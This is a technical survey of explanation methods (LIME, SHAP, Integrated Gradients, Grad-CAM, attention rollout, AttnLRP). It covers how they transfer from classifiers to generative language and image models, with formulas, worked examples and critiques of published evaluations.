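# Explanation methods for classifiers and for generative AI models: which transfer, which do not, and how to compare them

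## What has to be explained in a classifier and in a generator

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Most of its methods date from when the models being explained were classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam and scans into healthy or diseased. An explanation of a classifier typically lists the words or image regions that pushed the answer one way or the other. Researchers now apply the same methods to models that generate text and images, where it is less obvious what such a list would explain.

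A discriminative model maps an input to a label or a score. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes two typical cases, both built on BERT, a language model that processes text but does not generate it. In the first, researchers trained BERT to detect fake news and used LIME to mark the words that raised the probability of the label "fake". LIME alters an input many times, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. In the second, another group applied a variant of SHAP to a BERT model that classifies tweets by sentiment, to show how far and in which direction each word moved the prediction. SHAP divides the prediction among the parts of the input using a rule from cooperative game theory. Both are input attribution methods, which score each part of the input for its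 effect on the prediction.

A generative model produces new text, images or other data, usually by sampling from a learned distribution. In *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, Schneider (2024) described a shift from AI that could "recognize" to AI that could "generate". His survey is now mainly a record of an early stage of research on explaining generative AI. He found no earlier review of the subject as a whole, and he said little about how to evaluate explanations.

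### Where the line between the two blurs

A large language model writes autoregressively, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step the model takes the prompt and everything written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. That step is classification, with tens of thousands of classes in place of two. A sampling procedure then picks a token, either the likeliest one or the result of a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole text is a product over the steps:

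$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\cdot p(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\cdots p(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the $t$-th token, given the prompt and the tokens already generated, $y_{<t}$.

The same model can also work as a classifier. A user can ask it for an essay on online harassment, or for a one-word verdict on whether a given message is harassment. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a systematic literature review from the University of Jyväskylä, includes a study in which Biswal used LIME and SHAP to score how much each word contributed to the harassment verdicts of Mistral-7B, a text generator fine-tuned for the task. Because the model was classifying messages, the study is weak evidence about explaining generated text.

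Many image generators work by diffusion. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adds a little random noise to an image until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. As Schneider describes it, each noising step shrinks the previous image slightly and adds noise of variance $\beta_t$, so the next image is drawn from $N(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I)$. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the learned reversal step by step, guided by a text prompt. Some language models work in a related way, starting from a sequence of blanks and filling them in over several rounds, without a fixed left-to-right order. No step in an image diffusion model chooses among named classes, so describing a generator as a classifier run many times fits text much better than images.

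### Four choices behind an input attribution

Given a hotel review of about 200 words, a sentiment classifier might return "positive, 0.91", and a language model might return a 40-word summary that mentions the spotless room, the kind staff and the lift that was out of order. To attribute either output to parts of the review, an analyst has to settle the explanation target (the number to be explained), the input units, how to remove a unit, and the access to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) opens its reporting checklist for attribution studies with much the same items. The paper's central claim is that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

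For the classifier a target lies ready. Suppose that without the word "spotless" the score falls from 0.91 to 0.79; a simple attribution then gives "spotless" 0.12. The summary comes with no such number, and nobody can subtract one summary from another. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, fill the gap with a scalarizer, a function that turns a generated output into one number. Where the model's probabilities are available, they use the average log probability of the original output:

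$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\,(y^{o}_t\mid y^{o}_{<t},\,x)$$

Here $y^{o}$ is the model's summary of the intact hotel review, $\ell$ is the summary's length in tokens, and $x$ is any altered version of the review. If removing the sentence about the lift lowers the average from −0.8 to −1.1, that sentence gets a score of 0.3. When $\ell=1$, the formula reduces to the log probability of a single choice, which researchers already explain in text classifiers.

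The classifier's 0.91 is a probability, but the analyst could equally explain its logarithm or the logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much this choice matters for a generator. The study ran one attribution method on answers that OLMoE, a small open language model, gave to 120 questions, and changed only the target. On a scale where 1 means identical order, the rankings of the prompt's tokens agreed at 0.57 between logit and log probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between probability and log probability. Probability and log probability can produce different rankings even though the logarithm never changes which of two probabilities is larger. This is because the method adds up gradients at many points between a blank input and the real one, and a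 probability target gives more weight to points where the token being explained is already likely.

The language model can also return a different summary on each run, whereas the classifier returns 0.91 every time. The formula above handles this by holding one summary fixed and measuring how probable it remains as the hotel review changes. To test an attribution of a whole passage, Nguyen likewise recommends altering the prompt and re-scoring the original text, because scoring newly generated text would not test the attribution of the original.

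Next the analyst must decide what counts as a unit of input, which for a short text is usually a word. Word scores for a long document take a lot of computation and are hard to read, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues score paragraphs or sentences first, then score phrases and words only within a selected few. A generator raises a further difficulty because it produces its output in several steps. When the model writes word 30 of the summary, its input includes the preceding 29 words, which may predict word 30 better than the hotel review does.

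Nguyen illustrates this with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every input can receive a score, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est". If the analyst holds the French words fixed and scores only the prompt, the credit goes to "black". In the OLMoE experiment, the model's own earlier tokens took 29% of the attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%, with the rest on formatting tokens. Restricting the scores to the prompt also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, replacing about half of the top five. Suppose the hotel summary mentions a pool that the hotel review does not. A map for the word "pool" may put most of its weight on the summary's own preceding words, and a reader may conclude that the hotel review had no part in the error. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. It matters in practice because it leads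 the developer to examine how the model picks its words rather than a passage in the source. Intermediate steps are even harder to credit in diffusion models, because the score of the final output does not split into a sum over denoising stages. The analyst has to disturb a stage and measure what happens to the result.

Attribution compares an input with a version from which something is missing, and there is no neutral way to remove part of a text. One can delete a word, replace it with a mask, have another language model write a substitute, or set the word's numerical representation inside the network to zero. Sarpong and Commey show how much the result depends on the reference input, or baseline, using the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, which equals 1 at the input (1, 1). They explain that value with Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input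 and adds up each variable's effect along the way. From the baseline (0, 0), both variables rise together and each gets $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$. From (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. Both answers are correct for their baselines. With a generator, a careless removal can also change the task. If the instruction to summarise is removed, for example, the model may do something else. The framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore lets the analyst exempt such parts of the prompt from removal.

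An analyst's access to the model limits which of these methods can be used. Integrated Gradients requires access to the network's internals, and the average log probability requires the model's probability for each token. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) considers users who can reach a proprietary model only through its interface, where internal signals are unavailable. It describes perturbation methods, which alter the input and observe the output, as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation for generative tasks. LIME by default uses thousands of altered inputs. Each one takes a single pass through the network for the sentiment classifier, and so does re-scoring an existing summary. But an analyst who receives only text must have the model write a new summary for each altered input, at roughly one pass per token,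 and then measure its similarity to the original. Unless the model always picks the most likely token, part of the difference between the summaries is sampling noise.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and three tests of transfer

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Suppose the sentiment classifier has learned that long hotel reviews are mostly complaints, and gives this one a high score because it is short. An explanation that highlights "spotless" and "kind" would convince almost any reader but would be unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey object to evaluating attributions against human annotations for the same reason, since an attribution can match the annotations perfectly while the model relies on something outside them. Tests of faithfulness instead check how the model behaves. In a deletion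 test, the researcher removes units one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and checks whether the target falls faster than when units are removed in random order. An insertion test adds them back in the same order.

Unlike classifiers, generators can write explanations of their own output, and fluent prose is persuasive. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) cites several studies in which people found these explanations plausible even though they were unfaithful to the model's computation.

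"This method transfers to generative models" can mean that one can compute the method on the new model, that its mathematical guarantees still hold there, or that its measured quality, above all its faithfulness, holds up. A method can pass one of these three tests of transfer and fail another.

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Integrated Gradients guarantees completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the target at the actual input and the target at the baseline. In OLMoE, the router switches abruptly between sub-networks as the input moves along the line from the baseline, and gradients do not capture these jumps. The method still runs, but the guarantee fails. With 200 points along the line, the sum of the scores was still off by a median of 47% of the difference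 it should have equalled. Yet ranking the input by these scores beat random order for 91% of the generated tokens in deletion tests and for 78% in insertion tests. Random order is a low bar and the answers were at most 16 tokens long, so this does not establish that the method works for summaries, but it does show that scores can remain informative when the guarantee fails. Nguyen also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that even methods with completeness and linearity can do no better than guessing on some concrete tasks, such as finding a feature on which a model wrongly relies.

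### Two positions on what to expect

*Explainable Generative AI*, a review from Jyväskylä, calls the applicability of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM (a heat-map method for image classifiers) to generative models "fundamentally limited". The reviewers argue that these methods assume a deterministic output and a stable boundary between classes, whereas generators sample over many steps. They add that a generator's output depends on internal representations that do not correspond to parts of the input, and that the methods' scores are often unstable. Many studies use the methods anyway, but the reviewers see this as borrowing rather than validation. They want explanations to account for the mechanisms that produce a whole family of possible outputs.

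Others, such as Monteiro Paes and colleagues, keep the methods and look for a suitable target. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) grants that the extension is "less straightforward" when the output is a sequence, but uses their framework to explain question-answering models. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), which carries a LIME-like method over to generative models, claims only that such explanations give meaningful insight without complete transparency. The earlier reviews that the Jyväskylä team read are divided in the same way. Some favour adapting SHAP and Grad-CAM, and others call for entirely new approaches.

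The pessimistic arguments are not equally strong. Sampling is random, but the probability a model assigns to a given summary is not, so explaining that probability means explaining a function as deterministic as a classifier. Internal representations that do not line up with the input are just as common in deep classifiers, so they do not distinguish classifiers from generators. Instability has to be measured, and the reviewers' evidence on it has a gap because they searched peer-reviewed work only up to April 2025, excluded preprints, and acknowledge that they may have missed very recent developments.

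Their claim about families of outputs is stronger. An attribution for one summary explains why that text was likely, but not why another run would have left out the broken lift. Changing the target of the explanation may help here too. An analyst could explain the share of, say, fifty sampled summaries that mention the lift. That share is again a single number that LIME or SHAP can work with, though each altered input would take fifty times the computation.

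## Shapley values and local surrogates applied to generated text

When a model's output is text, a scalarizer provides the number that SHAP and LIME explain. Only some scalarizers preserve the methods' mathematical guarantees.

### The two methods on a class score

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. In an explanation, the members are the parts of the input and the earnings are the model's score. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts, and let $v(S)$ be the score when only the parts in $S$ are present. Game theorists call such a subset a coalition. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

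$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the amount that part $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that part $i$ adds across all orderings.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the text "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive. It gives "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0.5. Adding "not" to the empty text lowers the probability by 0.1, and adding it to "bad" raises the probability by 0.6. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these two changes, 0.25. The same calculation gives "bad" a value of −0.05. The two values add up to 0.2, the difference between the probabilities for the full text and the empty one.

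Shapley values always add up in this way, a property called efficiency. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026), which uses them to divide a server's electricity use among the requests it handles, lists efficiency with three other axioms. Interchangeable parts get equal values (symmetry), a part that never changes the score gets zero (null player), and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each (additivity). Shapley values are the only division that satisfies all four. According to the same paper, an exact calculation takes 255 runs for 8 parts and about 4.3 billion for 32. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models' predictions on financial text, also names computation as a notable limitation. In practice, analysts draw random orderings, add the parts one at a time and average each part's changes to the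 score, which gives an unbiased estimate.

LIME takes a different route. It fits a linear model to the scores of many altered texts:

$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\ \sum_{k}\pi\big(z^{(k)}\big)\Big(w_0+w^{\top}z^{(k)}-f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big)^2+\lambda R(w)$$

Here $z^{(k)}$ records which parts are present (1) or absent (0) in the altered text $x^{(k)}$, and $f$ is the model's score. The weight $\pi$ is usually larger for texts closer to the original. The coefficients $w$ are the explanation, and the penalty $R$ keeps them small or sets many of them to zero.

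The coefficients depend heavily on the choice of weights. If the analyst fits all four versions of "not bad" without a penalty and halves the weight for each missing word, "not" gets 0.37 and "bad" gets 0.07. The classifier is the same, but the coefficient for "bad" has changed from negative to positive, and the coefficients no longer add up to 0.2. Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME whose weights make the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

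### A log probability for a whole text

Meta released one of the first general tools for applying these methods to generators. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended the open-source library Captum so that it could explain the summed log probability of a chosen output. MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, averages the token log probabilities instead of summing them. When the output is one token, this average is an ordinary class log probability, so the Shapley values and LIME coefficients are exactly those of a text classifier.

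Additivity extends the result to longer outputs. The log probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the Shapley value of each input part for the average is the average of its values for the single tokens:

$$\phi_i(\text{text})=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\phi_i\big(\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\big)$$

The Shapley explanation of a 40-token summary is the mean of 40 classifier explanations, one per token, each computed with the earlier tokens of the summary held fixed. This mean still satisfies all four Shapley axioms. LIME's coefficients for the summary are also the mean of its coefficients for each token, if the regression is fitted without a penalty.

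The averaging can, however, hide opposing effects on different parts of the output. Miglani and colleagues gave a language model the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and used sampled Shapley values to explain each hobby in the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The city scored +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These scores sum to −0.07, so an explanation of the three hobbies as a whole would suggest that the city hardly mattered. The occupation, which scored 0.76, −0.20 and 0.03, would have the highest total.

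Miglani and colleagues point to a possible bias in the separate scores, because the name "Dave" and the pronoun "His" raised the probability of golf and lowered that of cooking. But the score for cooking is conditional on a list that already contains golf and hiking, so it does not show that the model would be less likely to name cooking as Dave's first hobby.

Captum also lets the analyst choose what replaces a removed part. Deleting the token "Palm" would leave a city that does not exist in Florida, and the model's output for a garbled address is of little interest. The library can instead replace the city with "Seattle", or draw a replacement from a list of names. It can also score closely related parts, such as city and state, as one unit.

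### MExGen's steps when only text is available

Many commercial models return text without full probabilities. A short list of the likeliest tokens is not enough for the average log probability, because an altered prompt can make the original words very improbable and push them off the list. MExGen then has to compare newly written outputs with the original, and its scalarizers for this purpose include

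- the cosine similarity between numerical representations (embeddings) of the two texts;
- BERTScore, which matches the tokens of the two texts by their meaning in context;
- BARTScore, the average log probability with which a second model would produce the original output when given the new one;
- a score from a model trained to judge whether one text implies another.

None of these reduces to the classifier case when the output is a single word. The similarity between "positive" and "negative" depends on the embedding model, not on the classifier's confidence. If a small change in the input does not change the chosen word, the similarity stays the same, however much the probabilities have moved.

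*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* uses another text-only target, the Wasserstein distance between the model's outputs for the original and changed prompts. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. The method then fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does. Because it changes only the written instruction, it also works for image editors, where it can score the word "snowing" in a request to change the weather.

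After choosing a scalarizer, an analyst using MExGen splits the input with a grammatical parser into sentences and, where needed, into phrases of up to ten tokens or single words. In the summarisation experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored whole sentences, then split up to three high-scoring ones into phrases. For question answering, they split only the highest-scoring sentence, into words.

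To keep the number of model calls proportional to the number of units, they adapted both methods:

- L-SHAP, an existing local version of SHAP, removes a unit alone and together with up to two of its four nearest neighbours. That takes at most 22 calls per unit.
- C-LIME, their version of LIME, uses ten altered texts per unit and removes no more than three units at once.

For a text of 20 sentences, this means at most 440 calls for L-SHAP and 200 for C-LIME, while exact Shapley values would take over a million. L-SHAP lacks the efficiency property of Shapley values, so its scores need not add up to any particular total. It also misses joint effects between distant sentences. If a review mentions the broken lift in its first and last sentences, removing either one may change nothing, and L-SHAP never removes both together.

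### What the evaluations of MExGen found

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran deletion tests of the framework on the first 100 test articles from each of two news summarisation datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on 200 questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. They plotted the fall in the target and computed the area under the curve over the first 20% of tokens deleted. A larger area means the method found more influential text. For comparison, they ran PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, with at least as many model calls.

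| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Removing one unit at a time | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

In the paper's results, C-LIME has three clear wins, one tie and one loss to L-SHAP, so the paper slightly overstates its record in describing it as consistently the best method. Its lead over PartitionSHAP is large for DistilBart, a summariser with 306 million parameters, and small for the other two models. On DistilBart, even crudely removing one unit at a time easily beats PartitionSHAP, which suggests that much of the gain there comes from working with whole sentences and phrases rather than from the attribution algorithm.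 The largest model, Flan-UL2, has 20 billion parameters and is several years old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

The choice of scalarizer also changed the rankings. Explanations based on the average log probability performed well even when the test measured the fall in BERTScore or BARTScore, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log probability wherever it is available. Among the text-only measures, BERTScore produced the rankings most similar to those from log probability.

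They also surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each participant saw XSUM articles with DistilBart summaries and coloured highlights, and made seven pairwise comparisons. Participants were asked which explanation better showed how the model had produced the summary. When C-LIME produced the highlights, 54.5% chose BERTScore and 35.2% chose log probability. With L-SHAP, the figures were 60.2% and 34.1%. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, but their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly ($p=0.57$).

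These answers fit poorly with the results of the deletion test on the same model and dataset, where C-LIME and L-SHAP tied and PartitionSHAP was far behind. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude from the preference for BERTScore that an analyst with access only to text may sometimes lose nothing. The survey cannot support that conclusion, because the participants could not observe what DistilBart computed. The participants were judging plausibility, as the researchers more or less concede in their limitations section.

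### When each run gives a different answer

With text-only scalarizers, sampling the model's output can violate the Shapley axioms, a problem that classifiers do not have. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) found that efficiency fails if the model writes a new answer each time a coalition appears in the formula.

Take a prompt that lists two symptoms, fever and cough, and asks for a diagnosis. The score of a coalition is the similarity between the answer to that shortened prompt and the answer to the full one. Suppose the full prompt scores 1, a prompt with no symptoms scores 0, and cough alone scores 0.3. Fever alone appears twice in the calculation, once in the value of each symptom. The model's first answer scores 0.6 and its second scores 0.4:

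$$\phi_{\text{fever}}=\tfrac12(0.6-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.3)=0.65$$

$$\phi_{\text{cough}}=\tfrac12(0.3-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.4)=0.45$$

The sum is 1.1, but the total to divide was 1. In a deterministic model, the score for fever alone would be added once and subtracted once, so it would cancel. Here the two draws of that score differ, and half the difference, 0.1, remains in the sum.

Naudot and colleagues restore the sum by caching the first answer for each coalition and reusing it throughout. Fever gets 0.65 and cough 0.35 if the model happens to produce the 0.6 answer first, but 0.55 and 0.45 if it produces the 0.4 answer first. Both pairs add up to 1 and satisfy the axioms for one particular set of draws, but neither describes the distribution of answers the model might give. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is. Storing the average score of many answers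 per coalition would keep the sum and better reflect the distribution, but would require generating many times more answers.

They report that symmetry and the null player axiom still hold under fresh sampling, but only conditionally. A symptom gets a Shapley value of zero if adding it never changes any observed score. Since two answers to the same prompt can differ, a symptom that the model does not use will usually get a nonzero value.

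Caching also reduces the number of calls, from about 10,000 to 1,024 for ten symptoms. A variant that needs even fewer calls moves a window along the list. It computes Shapley values for the features inside the window while leaving all the others in the prompt, then averages each feature's values over the windows that contain it. With a window of three, ten symptoms take 64 calls.

This variant breaks efficiency and symmetry even for a deterministic model. Naudot and colleagues prove this with an example that has four features, $a$ to $d$, and a window of two. The coalitions $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ score 1, all four features together score 2, and every other coalition scores 0. The values printed in the paper leave out the features outside the window, although the algorithm includes them. The conclusion still holds when they are included. $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ then get 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5,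 which add up to 3.25 instead of 2, and $a$ and $c$ get different values although they play identical roles.

In a test on symptom lists with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, the cached values agreed most consistently with the uncached ones, and the scores from removing one symptom at a time agreed least consistently. The test used the uncached values as the gold standard, although they are noisy.

An analyst with access to probabilities can avoid the difficulty by explaining the log probability of a fixed answer. Computing it involves no random draw, so the Shapley values add up without caching.

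### Replacing a token with everything it might have been

A fixed output still leaves the question of how to remove a part of the prompt. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, answer it with the model's own probabilities. Instead of deleting a token or masking it, they average over every token in the vocabulary that could have stood in its place. The score of the token in position $i$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $r$, is

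$$A_i=\log\frac{p(r\mid x)}{\sum_{u}p(r\mid x_{i\to u})\,p(u\mid x_{-i})}$$

where $x_{i\to u}$ is the prompt with token $u$ in position $i$, and $x_{-i}$ is the prompt with that position left open. A language model normally predicts only from left to right. To get $p(u\mid x_{-i})$, Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which weighs each candidate by how well it follows the earlier tokens and how well it predicts the later ones.

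In one of their cases, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was given a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked for its launch date, and its reply was muddled. The model's tokenizer splits the opening word, "Passage", into two tokens. The second, "age", had a negative score, meaning that the reply would have been more likely with other tokens in its place. The leading alternative was "entence". When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the reply clearly gave the answer as 1997. The nonsense word "Passentence" worked just as well.

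They compared the score with LIME and four other methods on six small models and seven prompts. On several measures of faithfulness, it was better or about as good in most cases, but seven prompts is very few. The method is also slow because each prompt token requires a pass over the whole vocabulary, and they have not yet tested whether using only the most likely replacements would be enough. A word that is easy to predict from the rest of the prompt scores close to zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. Like any method that removes one token at a time, this one can also miss the joint effects of several tokens.

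Shilpika and colleagues note that graphics processors can return slightly different log probabilities even for a fixed output, because the order of parallel additions affects rounding. They had to enforce deterministic settings, which slowed the computation.

### Long prompts and joint effects

A model may answer a question from hundreds of retrieved documents, so even a number of model calls that grows linearly with the number of documents takes a lot of compute. *TracLLM* (2025) divides the documents into groups, scores the groups, keeps the $K$ best and divides those again. It proves that this search keeps the texts responsible for the output in two idealised cases, one where any of these texts is enough to produce the output and one where all of them are needed. In both cases, every group that contains a responsible text has a Shapley value above zero. If there are $m$ responsible texts,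 there are at most $m$ such groups, so the search keeps them all when $K$ is at least $m$. The proof treats an output as either reproduced exactly or not reproduced at all. This works for a deterministic model, but with sampling, even the unaltered prompt may fail to reproduce the original output.

Any list with one score per part represents joint effects poorly. In the "not bad" example, the interaction of the two words is the score of both, minus the scores of each alone, plus the score of the empty text: $0.7-0.4-0.1+0.5=0.7$. This is far larger than either word's own value. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) measured such effects among five components of a language model agent's scaffolding, the added instructions that structure its work. There are only 32 combinations, so the study could run them all and compute exact values. It found 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger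 set than to a smaller one, contrary to the usual assumption of diminishing returns. Choosing components one at a time based on individual benefit was therefore unreliable.

SHAP-IQ generalises Shapley values to groups of any size, and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to estimate such values with less computation. A text of only twenty sentences has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples of sentences, and a reader would struggle with a list that long even if computing it took no time.

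### Limits that classifiers and generators share

Some problems with these methods are not specific to generated text. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that Shapley values and LIME give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to what the model predicts but help it to correct another input. For example, a model that diagnoses disease from the brightness of tissue may subtract the brightness of the background. The background then gets a score, although it carries no information about disease on its own. This is a fault if the explanation is meant to show what is related to the disease, but not if it is meant to show what the model uses.

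Correlated inputs also cause trouble. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), who are independent researchers, claim in their preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, and that the order of two such features amounts to a coin flip. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble, which seems impractical for large language models if it means training several of them. Text is full of parts that go together, such as a city and its state. Captum lets users group such parts, which at least avoids having to rank one above the other.

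*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general result. It covers any method that is linear and complete (completeness is another name for efficiency), including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from a score about how the model would behave if the input changed.

Suppose two models each have one input that takes the values 0 to 4, and the baseline is a model's average output over all five. For these values, model A returns 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and model B returns 0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Both models average 0.5 and return 0.6 at the input 2, so a complete method must give the input a score of 0.1 in each case. Yet raising the input to 3 raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B, so no rule based only on the score can distinguish the two models.

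Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general for model classes that are moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. In the worst case, any test that infers the model's local behaviour from the scores can do no better than random guessing. The same applies to finding features the model wrongly relies on, and to recourse, which means advising people which input to change for a better outcome. The theorem does not cover LIME, though their experiments included it.

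The argument applies whether the output is a class score or the log probability of a text, so the theorem covers generators too. However, it assumes inputs that are continuous or take more than a few values. Embeddings meet this condition, and so, arguably, does a position in a prompt that could hold any word in the vocabulary. The theorem doesn't cover a sentence that can only be present or absent. If such a sentence is the only unit, its Shapley value is exactly the effect of deleting it.

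With two units, the Shapley values are ambiguous again, and an example shows this without the theorem. A second classifier might give "not bad" 0.7, "not" 0.75, "bad" 0.45 and an empty text 0.5. Its Shapley values are 0.25 and −0.05, the same as the first classifier's. But deleting "bad" from the full text raises this classifier's score by 0.05, whereas it lowered the first one's by 0.3.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define the question concretely and then query the model directly on the relevant inputs, which can outperform more elaborate attribution methods. For example, to find out whether a hotel summary would still mention the broken lift without a certain input sentence, a user can delete that sentence and generate the summary fifty times. SHAP or LIME may still help the user decide which of 200 sentences to delete first.

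## Heat maps from gradients, relevance and attention

SHAP and LIME need only a model's outputs, but they have to run the model many times. An analyst who can also access the network's internals can score every part of an input with as little as one forward pass and one backward pass. For an image classifier, the scores form a heat map over the picture. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, attention rollout and AttnLRP are four such methods. Each relies on particular features of the network, so it can fail on a new model, even another classifier.

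### What each method assumes about the network

The gradient of a class score with respect to an input value is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly. It misleads once the score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises in step with an input $x$ until $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the score would be zero without the input. Integrated gradients avoids this because it covers the whole line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

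$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F_c$ is the score of class $c$. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the input gets $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the whole score. The method works with any architecture in which gradients account for all of the change in the score along the line, which they did not in OLMoE.

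Grad-CAM is more demanding. Its inventors designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. The last layers of such a network produce a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each record where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient and adds the maps together:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

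$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is its number of cells, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The method assumes that each grid cell still corresponds to the same place in the image, and that the class score is close to a weighted sum of the maps' averages. The second assumption is exactly true in many convolutional networks, because their final step averages each map and applies a linear classifier.

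Vision transformers break it. They cut the image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The original design adds a class token, from which the network computes the class scores. The tokens exchange information through attention:

$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad O=AV$$

The network computes the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ from the tokens, and $d$ is the length of a query. The output for token $i$ is an average of the values of all tokens, weighted by row $i$ of $A$, which sums to 1. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned matrices.

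Attention rollout multiplies these weights through the layers:

$$R_L=\tfrac12(A_L+I)\,R_{L-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

$A_L$ is the attention matrix of layer $L$, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which copies each token's content forward unchanged. Rollout gives attention and this copy equal weight, so if the class token gives a patch a weight of 0.8 in the first layer, rollout counts it as 0.4. The heat map is the class token's row after the last layer. Rollout therefore needs a class token and an attention matrix that covers the whole image. The formula does not depend on the class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets the same map for either label.

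AttnLRP does start from a particular output. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes the score of the chosen class as a total amount of "relevance" and divides it among the neurons, one layer at a time, back to the input. For a linear layer the rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

where $z_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron computes $3x_1-x_2$ from the inputs 2 and 1, its output is 5. A relevance of 5 then divides into 6 for the first input and −1 for the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

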